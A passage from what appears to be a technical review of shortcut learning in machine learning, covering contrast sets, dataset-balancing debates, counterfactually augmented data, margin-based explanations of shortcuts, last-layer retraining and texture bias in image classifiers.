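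Scores fell most on DROP, which had no human comparison and whose editors deliberately added reasoning steps to some questions. Those added steps don't seem to be the main cause of the decline. In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and 47.3 on questions where the editors had changed the order of events.

A drop of this kind shows that the original test set overstated the model's ability and that the model's *decision boundary*, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another, is in the wrong place near these items. It doesn't show why the boundary is misplaced. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the models had "overfit" to artifacts in the datasets. That is plausible, but they tested one model with one training set for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether different data or a different model would have avoided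 the errors.

A good score on a contrast set proves even less than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power", because nobody can write down every input near a test item, and the model may fail on the ones left out.

### Should any single word predict the answer?

We can blame the data for such errors only if we know which associations in the data count as flaws. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend the strict principle that Du and colleagues start from: no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task. With two labels, p(y | xᵢ) should equal 0.5 for every word xᵢ. Even "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review, because a competent reader knows it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a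 *competency problem*.

Real datasets don't meet it, and a simple model of human bias shows why. Imagine that people draw examples from an ideal, balanced source, but whenever a negative example contains "amazing", they throw it away with probability r and draw again. Among examples with "amazing", positive and negative ones then survive in the ratio 1 to (1 − r), so

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r).

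With no bias, this is 0.5. If people discard half of the negative examples, it rises to two thirds, and collecting more data the same way won't lower it.

To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ of a label among the n examples that contain a word with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Suppose 55 per cent of the examples containing some word are positive, and the expected share is 50 per cent. If the word appears in 100 examples, z is 1, which could easily be chance. If it appears in 10,000, z is 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. The test therefore finds weak associations between very common words and a label, which a ranking by strength would miss. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to".

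Slight associations may still affect a model. The researchers gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. The probability of "entailment" was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. But a model can lean towards a label when given only one word and still ignore that word in a full sentence pair. The researchers warn that such unnatural inputs may not reflect how the model treats words in context.

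They also applied the test to the parsing data. Many of the verb-preposition combinations in the contrast set were tied to one attachment in the training sentences, significantly or nearly so. These ties are a likely source of the parser's fixed preferences, although only retraining on balanced sentences could confirm it. Some of them are also facts of English that a parser should learn. For example, "of" after "have" almost never attaches to the verb.

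### When edits remove an artifact

The theory also predicts when edited items will be free of an artifact. Let sᵢ be the probability that an edit changes the label when word i is in the edited text, and eᵢ the probability that the edit adds or removes that word. If these quantities are independent of each other and of the words present, the edited items are balanced for word i only if the original data were balanced, eᵢ = 1, or sᵢ = ½.

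Setting eᵢ = 1 would mean adding every missing word to every text, which is absurd, so the remaining option is sᵢ = ½. If an edit changes the label half the time regardless of which words are present, the new label is effectively random and no word can predict it.

The 2020 contrast sets fit this prediction. For the median word in BoolQ, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In IMDb the editors reversed the sentiment of every review, and the word associations were about as strong afterwards as before. Gardner and colleagues treat the proof only as a guideline for people who edit data, because no human editor would satisfy its independence assumptions.

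### Objections to the strict standard

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the strict standard treats very different associations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive restaurant reviews. Replacing "pizza" with another food usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

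In a simple model, each review is about either pizza or sushi and is either positive or negative. Pizza-positive and sushi-negative reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80 per cent of pizza reviews are positive, so the food predicts sentiment even though swapping it never changes a review's sentiment. In another city α might be negative, and a classifier that had learned to predict sentiment from the food would fail.

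Conversely, if "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, no single word predicts the sentiment, even though changing any of them can reverse it. So a dataset can pass the z-test for words that matter a great deal. It can also fail the test without being flawed, since real reviewers don't use negation in exactly these proportions. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful associations requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that an actor's name shouldn't affect the verdict on a film. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks, features that the label partly depends on are more common than purely irrelevant ones.

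Part of the disagreement is about what a dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a practical sentiment classifier should use "amazing", and they want to exclude it only from a test of whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful to someone who has found a suspicious cue in a working model, because it depends on whether the right answer changes when the cue does. But by that criterion "not" is no worse a cue than "delicious", although negation words were among the artifacts that first worried people about inference data.

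Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can work even in principle. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data pass the strict standard. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good".

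Someone could balance the pairs as well, but then "very good" would have to be negative as often as positive, leaving nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would work. They also question whether it would be desirable, since readers constantly rely on default assumptions, such as that people like getting presents. They accept that balancing can repair particular faults, such as some harmful associations, but argue against expecting it to produce a clean dataset.

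### Training on the edits

If the data are at fault, retraining the same learner on repaired data should help. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They had crowdworkers rewrite film reviews to reverse the sentiment without unnecessary changes, then combined the rewrites with the originals to make *counterfactually augmented data* for training. Any word that the workers left alone appears equally often with both labels in the combined data, so words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the sentiment.

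The researchers trained several kinds of classifier. One was a linear classifier that sees only which words a review contains and how often, and another was BERT. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training reviews | Word counts: original reviews | Word counts: rewritten reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
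| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The lower two rows use the same number of reviews and the same learners, and differ only in the content of the data. That change raised the word-count classifier's accuracy on rewritten reviews from little better than guessing to 87.3 per cent, so the data were responsible for its failure. But the learner was responsible too. In the top row, where both learners were trained on the same 1,700 originals, BERT reached 82.2 per cent on the rewritten reviews and the word-count classifier reached 51.0. A better learner would therefore have removed most of the errors without any new data.

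A classifier that ignores word order can't understand a sentence, yet it labelled 87.3 per cent of the rewrites correctly once it had suitable training data. A high score on edited items is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and BERT's success on them doesn't settle whether it understands reviews or just adds up positive and negative words.

The gains might partly come from learning the crowdworkers' editing habits, since BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. Text from other sources is a better test, because editing habits can't easily explain gains there. Those gains were smaller, but BERT trained with the rewrites still did better than BERT trained with the same number of originals, by 85.1 to 80.0 per cent on Amazon reviews, 82.9 to 79.3 on Twitter posts and 89.4 to 85.3 on Yelp reviews.

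For sentence-pair inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited pairs were no more useful for training than the same number of ordinary pairs and sometimes made models less robust.

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose an editor turns an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears with both labels, so the pair teaches a model to rely on the verb and ignore the number of children, even though changing "two children" to "three children" would also have changed the answer.

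They prove a version of this for a linear model with two groups of *robust* features, whose relation to the label never changes, and one group of spurious features. If the edits change all the robust features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones, as intended. If the edits change only one robust group, the other looks just as irrelevant as the spurious features, and the model gives it no weight. Let μ be the vector of average values of the robust features for one label, scaled to length 1, and μ₁ the part of it that belongs to the edited group. Under the proof's simplifying assumptions, training on the edits is worse than not editing at all if

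‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

In other words, edits that cover less than about three quarters of the robust signal do harm.

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edited versions made only by inserting words. It scored 79.3 per cent on new insertions, while a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 74.9. On edits that added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0 per cent, compared with 69.3 for the other model. Mixing more kinds of edit into the same number of examples improved accuracy on MNLI, as the theory predicts.

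The edits also strengthened SNLI's existing link between negation and contradiction, making hypotheses with "no" or "not" more likely to be contradictions. On MNLI pairs where a negation doesn't signal a contradiction, models trained on the edits scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for models trained on ordinary pairs.

A successful retraining is therefore good evidence that the data were at fault. If retraining fails, the data may still be at fault, because the repaired version may still contain the cue or may have made it stronger. Anyone running this test should first measure the association in the new data.

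### Large language models

Large language models learn from too much text for anyone to balance by hand, but testing them with small edits is as easy as before. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) compares 28 models on questions that follow medical guidelines and on versions with changed patient information, which can make a safety rule start or stop applying. Average accuracy fell from 63.6 to 45.1 per cent on the changed versions, and every model did worse.

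The study also links cases in pairs and counts a pair as solved only if the model gets both right. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of the 28 models on changed cases, solved 48.3 per cent of the pairs. The paper attributes its lead to checking whether a rule's conditions applied rather than repeating a familiar warning about the drug. This suggests that the shortcut is to repeat the warning, but the drop on changed cases alone can't rule out that those cases are harder for everyone.

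*MemoReason* (2026) controls for the effect of unfamiliar names. It replaced the names and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions that require reasoning about the text. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, only three did, and the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names alone therefore don't explain the whole pattern. The models probably relied on facts they remembered from pretraining, which would make this a model flaw, since the documents contained what they needed.

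### Testing a model from the outside

An overseer who can't see a model's weights, activations or training data can still use a contrast set, because this requires only the model's inputs and outputs. The overseer can draw the original items from the cases that matter most, such as patients for whom a standard drug is dangerous. A similar approach works for reward models, using edited pairs of answers.

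The studies above suggest some precautions. People should answer both versions of each item, to show whether the edits made the items harder. The set should include edits that don't change the right answer, since otherwise a model that changes its answer after every edit would appear to track the right answer. It also helps to count how often the model gave the same answer to both versions, because that pattern suggests, as with the parser, that the model relied on text the edit didn't change.

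Experts should check the edits even if a model drafts them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models tried to make small changes to clinical questions that would shift the answer to a specified alternative, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 57.3 per cent of the failures, the change was plausible but didn't move the answer far enough. Testing a model on items it wrote is also risky. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English, a leading language model labelled all 416 items correctly, but it had written them itself.

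If the model fails on the contrast set, the overseer has good reason not to rely on it for similar cases, whatever its score on the standard test. Deciding whether to repair the data or the learner requires retraining, which usually only the developer can do. The overseer should keep some items private and use different kinds of edits in them than in the published items, because a developer who trains on the published items may teach the model to handle only those kinds of edits.

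## A linear classifier that prefers a shortcut to a perfect feature

Retraining on better data removed many of the errors described so far, but flawed data does not explain every shortcut. The usual explanation is that any learner trained to predict well will use a cue that improves its predictions on the training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a task in which the shortcut does not improve predictions, because another feature already gives the right answer every time. Standard training still produced a classifier that relied on the shortcut.

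### A shortcut that adds no information

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d input numbers:

x = (B·z, y, δ).

The second number is the label itself, so a classifier that uses only that number is always right. The first number is the shortcut, where z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, and the constant B makes the shortcut larger than the other numbers. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are random noise.

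Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples drawn with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, using gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In the test examples they set ρ to 0.1, so the shortcut indicated the wrong label nine times out of ten. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40 per cent of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

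Accuracy was about 90 per cent on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent where they disagreed. The noise is equally likely to push the output either way, so accuracy below 50 per cent when they disagree means that the shortcut outweighed the perfect feature. Since the noise is normally distributed, the two accuracies also imply that the shortcut contributed a little over twice as much to the output as the perfect feature did.

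Neither failed optimization nor an excess of parameters explains why the classifier prefers the shortcut. The final training loss was about one billionth, so training hadn't got stuck at a poor solution. The classifier had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, whereas many earlier explanations of shortcuts relied on models with more parameters than examples.

### Why the largest margin favours the shortcut

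The *margin* of an example is y·f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's output. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which grows with the classifier's confidence. Cross-entropy for one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. So gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier classifies every training example correctly.

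As *Position* (2026) summarises, mathematicians have proved that a linear model's weights approach the direction with the largest possible minimum margin for their length during training, and later work extended the result to some deep networks. Equivalently, among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, training moves toward the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

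The shortcut needs less weight because it is B times larger. To work this out by hand, let a be the margin from the perfect feature and s the margin from the shortcut when it agrees with the label. Let k be the number of training examples on which the shortcut disagrees (the exceptions), and let d now count only the noise dimensions.

The perfect feature has size 1, so a margin of a needs a weight of a, which adds a² to the squared norm of the weights. The shortcut has size B, so a margin of s needs a weight of only s/B, which adds s²/B². Where the shortcut agrees with the label, the two margins add up, and we can set a + s = 1. On the k exceptions, they give only a − s = 1 − 2s, so the remaining 2s must come from the noise.

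It can do so because, in many dimensions, each example's noise is almost unique. Add up the noise vectors of the k exceptions, each multiplied by its label and by a constant γ, and use the sum as the noise weights. Each exception then gains a margin of about γd, so γ must be 2s/d. The squared length of these weights is about γ²kd, which equals 4s²k/d. Ignoring cross terms between different examples' noise, training therefore minimises

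a² + s²/B² + 4s²k/d, with a + s = 1.

Substituting a = 1 − s and setting the derivative to zero gives

s = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/d).

For B = 10, k = 5 and d = 3,000, s is about 0.98 and a is about 0.02. The total penalty is 0.016, whereas using the perfect feature alone would give a penalty of 1. The classifier relies on the shortcut and memorises the five exceptions by their noise. A new exception has different noise, so the classifier gets it wrong.

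The shortcut's share of the margin depends mostly on the shortcut's scale. With B = 1, the formula gives s ≈ 0.50. Dividing the shortcut's column by ten halves that share, even though it removes no information.

This approximation doesn't hold for the paper's run, where k is near 100 and d is about 300. The noise weights also shift the margins of all the other examples at random, typically by 2s√(k/d). The shift is 0.08 in the worked example, small enough to ignore, but in the paper's run it would be larger than s. The formula would give s ≈ 0.43 and a ≈ 0.57 for that run, which reverses their actual order.

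Puli and colleagues also prove that the shortcut outweighs the perfect feature when exceptions are rare enough and B and d are large enough. But the constants in their proof require millions of noise dimensions per exception, so the theorem doesn't cover the run or the worked example. The run is the evidence that the effect also appears at ordinary sizes.

### Asking for equal margins

A shortcut raises the margin on some examples and lowers it on others, so training for equal margins discourages its use. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than input dimensions, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins on all the training examples must use the perfect feature alone. The classifier has too few weights on the noise dimensions to even out the differences that a shortcut creates.

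They turned this into a family of losses called *margin control*, which fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. One, which earlier researchers had proposed for other reasons, adds λ·f(x)² to cross-entropy. Another replaces each margin m in the loss with m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and T is a constant. This quantity peaks when m is about 1.28T, so increasing the margin beyond that doesn't reduce the loss further. On the artificial task, this loss led to nearly perfect test accuracy.

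The researchers then tried four such losses on three real datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the birds appear against a matching background of land or water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone is blond, and only 1 per cent of the pictures show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with a range for the four losses. Just Train Twice is a rival method that retrains with extra weight on examples a first model seems to misclassify.

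| Training | Group labels for tuning? | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Margin control | yes | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 |
| Standard | no | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Margin control | no | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat standard training on all three datasets. The bottom rows matter most in practice, because someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't label groups by it. The averages come from only two seeds. Changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved standard training's score on CelebA by more than 20 points, so the loss isn't the only part of the learner that matters.

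Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the preference for large margins is the whole cause. They analysed a linear network trained with squared error, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. Their data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster containing a share π of the data gets a weight of size

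w = π / (v + π),

where v is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose a shortcut cluster holds 45 per cent of the data and a cluster of exceptions holds 5 per cent. Their weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when v = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.83 when v = 0.01. So the common pattern can dominate just because examples vary, even when nothing rewards a large margin. Lim and colleagues also prove that as the penalty λ in the first margin-control loss grows without limit, the decision boundary approaches the one for squared error. Margin control can therefore leave the shortcut in place in their setting.

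The two results are compatible. The perfect feature in the artificial task has no noise, so squared error would find it too, but no pixel or simple combination of pixels in a photograph has exactly the same value for every waterbird. Margin control's gains on real data suggest that margins are part of the cause, and Lim and colleagues' analysis is a good reason to expect some of the problem to remain.

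### Predictivity and availability

The constant B is a simple example of what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, and its *predictivity* is the share of examples on which it predicts the right label. They generated data from a core feature with predictivity 0.9 and a shortcut that was at most as predictive, then multiplied the shortcut by a larger number to make it more available. They measured bias as how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

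When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in those with nonlinear units, while linear models were relatively unbiased. Under simplifying assumptions, Hermann and colleagues prove that availability biases a two-layer nonlinear network but not a linear one.

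That is consistent with the bias Puli and colleagues found in a linear classifier, because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the core feature is wrong a tenth of the time, and no linear classifier separates the two labels. Cross-entropy then has a single best solution, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight to match. In Puli and colleagues' task, many linear classifiers separate the labels perfectly, so the preference for small weights determines which one training approaches. A linear model is free of this bias only when no linear classifier separates the labels perfectly.

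Availability matters in pictures too. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of background or removed the background's colour. None of these changes alters how often each bird appears with each background, so counting those pairings would not reveal them.

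How available a feature is also depends on the learner. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a Transformer and a simpler network of fully connected layers on the same artificial data. Each feature was a string of bits whose value depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the string was odd or even. Longer strings are harder to learn. In one experiment, five short features each predicted the label correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a longer one always did.

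With 8,000 training examples, both networks mostly struggled to use the perfect feature once it was ten bits long. With unlimited fresh examples, the simpler network improved, while the Transformer often did worse. The two also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so architecture may not be the reason. Still, the comparison shows that different learners can use the same data differently, as BERT and RoBERTa did on MNLI.

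Studies of other parts of the learner don't yield a simple recommendation. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, found that convolutional networks resisted planted shortcuts better at low learning rates. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did better than plain stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious features. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes cases where Adam did worse. In one experiment with a spurious pixel, gradient descent did better than Adam when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

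### Features that a model has learned but underweights

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on the usual test pictures but 94 per cent when the birds appeared against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent. The first network could therefore recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

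This suggested a cheap repair, *last-layer retraining*. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the earlier layers as they were and fitted a new final layer to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the averages weighted by how common each group is in the training data:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
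|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

All four networks were pretrained, which may have supplied some of the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures that paired an easy digit with something harder. When the digit matched the label 95 or 99 per cent of the time, a new final layer could still recover the harder feature. When the digit always matched, the new layer succeeded if the harder half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

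*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, because in the two-layer network it studies, a simple shortcut eventually suppresses a more complex signal. Last-layer retraining can't recover a feature that the earlier layers don't represent.

Even when last-layer retraining works, the data may still have contributed to the shortcut. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested whether the method's success came from the new layer's preference for large margins, and found that better group balance in the retraining data explained most of it.

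The shortcut may also remain inside the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied a skin-cancer classifier trained on pictures in which colour patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 37 to 71 per cent, but the share of each neuron's heatmap that fell on the patch barely changed, averaging 0.40 before and 0.39 after. Heatmaps can mislead, but the result fits the same researchers' earlier conclusion, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), that retrained models remain susceptible to such correlations. Later training on biased data could presumably restore the classifier's reliance on the shortcut quite easily.

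### What the perfect feature shows about blame

Better data would also have removed the shortcut from Puli and colleagues' task. If they had drawn the training examples with ρ = 0.5, the shortcut would have lowered the margin on half of them by as much as it raised it on the other half, so it would not have reduced the weights the classifier needed. Le and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on Waterbirds when they raised the share of mismatched backgrounds from 5 to 50 per cent and kept the number of training pictures fixed. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 46 to 84 per cent, about the same as the 83 per cent for waterbirds over water.

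As in the stars and moons example, the data and the learner are both to blame, so the instruction not to blame dataset shift goes too far. The result supports the narrower claim that a learner can adopt a shortcut even when the shortcut doesn't improve the best possible prediction. The training examples contained all the information needed for the right answer, and training with another loss produced that answer without anyone specifying the shortcut.

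This argument requires a perfect feature to exist. If an X-ray is ambiguous, the hospital's pneumonia rate helps predict the label, and even an ideal learner would use it on that data. Puli and colleagues limit their claim to perception tasks, such as naming a hair colour, where the input determines the answer. They acknowledge that some CivilComments labels are ambiguous.

### When a developer reports a clean dataset

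An overseer who hears that a developer has cleaned the dataset should ask how. Puli and colleagues point out that giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change the largest-margin solution. That solution depends on which examples must reach a margin of 1, and giving an example more weight is like adding copies of it, which adds no new requirement.

In this run, the developer could include each of the roughly 100 exceptions nine times, to match the 900 examples where the shortcut agrees with the label. An audit would then find no association between the shortcut and the label, but a linear classifier trained for long enough would approach the same solution as before. Discarding 800 of the 900 agreeing examples would change the solution, but leave only 200 examples for 300 weights, making overfitting more likely. Collecting new exceptions avoids both problems.

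Adding a few exceptions may not be enough. In the worked example, increasing the number of exceptions from 5 to 50 only lowers the shortcut's share of the margin from 0.98 to about 0.93.

The developer may also have balanced the wrong cue, or only one of several. *DDB* (2025) points out that in CelebA, hair colour is associated with hair length and waviness as well as gender. Equal counts also don't guarantee varied examples. In experiments on small random subsets of Waterbirds in *Mind the Tail* (2026), controlling how many pictures came from each combination of bird and background raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3 to 63.7 per cent. A method that also selected for varied visual content scored higher.

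The overseer therefore needs results from the trained model, including its accuracy on new examples where the cue and the label disagree. Puli and colleagues' classifier had a perfect training score, and it would have scored about 84 per cent on test examples where the cue and the label agreed 90 per cent of the time, as in the original data. Only its 30 per cent accuracy on examples where they disagreed revealed that it relied on the cue.

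## Texture bias in image classifiers: a verdict revised twice

A well-known experiment on image classifiers also sets two cues against each other by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Researchers first attributed its result to the networks' architecture, then to their training, and most recently to flaws in the experiment.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers believed that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the rival idea that the networks rely mostly on texture. They define a texture as an image region with the same statistics throughout, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles.

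They first showed networks silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but these pictures also look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on, so unfamiliarity could explain the low scores.

The researchers therefore made pictures with more natural statistics. They took 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine these into 1,280 images, including a cat covered in elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed.

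The analysis left out images whose shape and texture came from the same category. In the rest, the researchers counted the answers that matched the shape (n_s) and the answers that matched the texture (n_t), and ignored all others. The *shape bias* is

n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. Among the four networks, all trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

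Readers understandably took this for a fact about convolutional networks, because the texture bias appeared in all four designs and also in a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) write in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the hypothesis of an inherent texture bias has shaped much of the later debate.

Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent. From this they concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

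They also showed how little shape information a network needs to classify ImageNet pictures. One network was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones.

A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar texture bias, so the bias isn't peculiar to ImageNet. Perhaps networks can classify most photograph collections adequately by texture, or perhaps the usual training methods add to the bias.

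### Crops, colours and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the architecture, the training objective and the augmentation separately. First they checked whether texture is easier for these networks to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small copies of another letter, and both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The small letters are an odd sort of texture, but the result shows that both architectures can learn overall shape.

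They then tested the effect of random cropping. In standard ImageNet training, the network receives a random rectangle covering 8 to 100 per cent of each photograph's area. A small crop can cut off most of an object's outline but still contain plenty of its surface, which makes shape a less reliable cue. When the researchers used the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, and that of the three other networks they tested rose by 5 to 9 points. Random cropping therefore increases texture bias, although Burgert and colleagues' summary of the study lists cropping among the techniques that increase shape bias.

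Other changes to the training pictures pushed ResNet-50 further towards shape. In this table each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages:

| Change to training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random crops) | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Distort the colours | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Add blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Add noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Make each crop cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
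| Apply the distortions more often | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Train three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Larger crops made the biggest single difference, 12.6 points. They also reduced accuracy, which helps explain why developers crop so aggressively. Developers who tune a network only for its ImageNet score will tend to choose settings that favour texture.

Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of architecture and objective as small. Replacing convolution with attention, for example, lowered shape bias from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. But AlexNet and VGG16, trained with the same settings, scored 28.2 and 11.2, a larger gap than cropping produced in either network. Training AlexNet to detect how far an image had been rotated, rather than to name the object, raised its shape bias from 29.8 to 47.0. So architecture and objective can each matter as much as cropping alone. Augmentation stands out because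 its effects are cumulative, and because no change of architecture or objective alone raised a network's shape bias above 50 per cent.

One of the objectives, SimCLR, trains a network without labels to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0 per cent when trained with SimCLR and 21.9 per cent with ordinary training. Adding SimCLR's augmentation to ordinary training raised the shape bias to 40.4 per cent, so the augmentation probably accounts for the gain.

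Hermann and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is the data. Under the division used in earlier sections, however, augmentation belongs to the learner, because the photographs and labels stayed the same in every row of the table. The disagreement is mostly about how to classify augmentation, since it changes the pictures that reach the network. The distinction still matters in practice, because a developer can reduce texture bias without collecting new photographs.

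A more recent experiment also points to training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training networks on pictures that imitate the development of human visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision raised their shape bias from 34 to 85 per cent. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 73 per cent, and of acuity alone to 41 per cent.

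These studies make a purely architectural explanation very hard to defend. But they all measured the bias with conflicting cues, so their conclusions depend on that measurement being sound.

### Doubts about the test

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran the experiment. Style transfer copies more than texture, so a "chair texture" may contain colours and recognisable pieces of chairs. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture fills more of the picture than the object does. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

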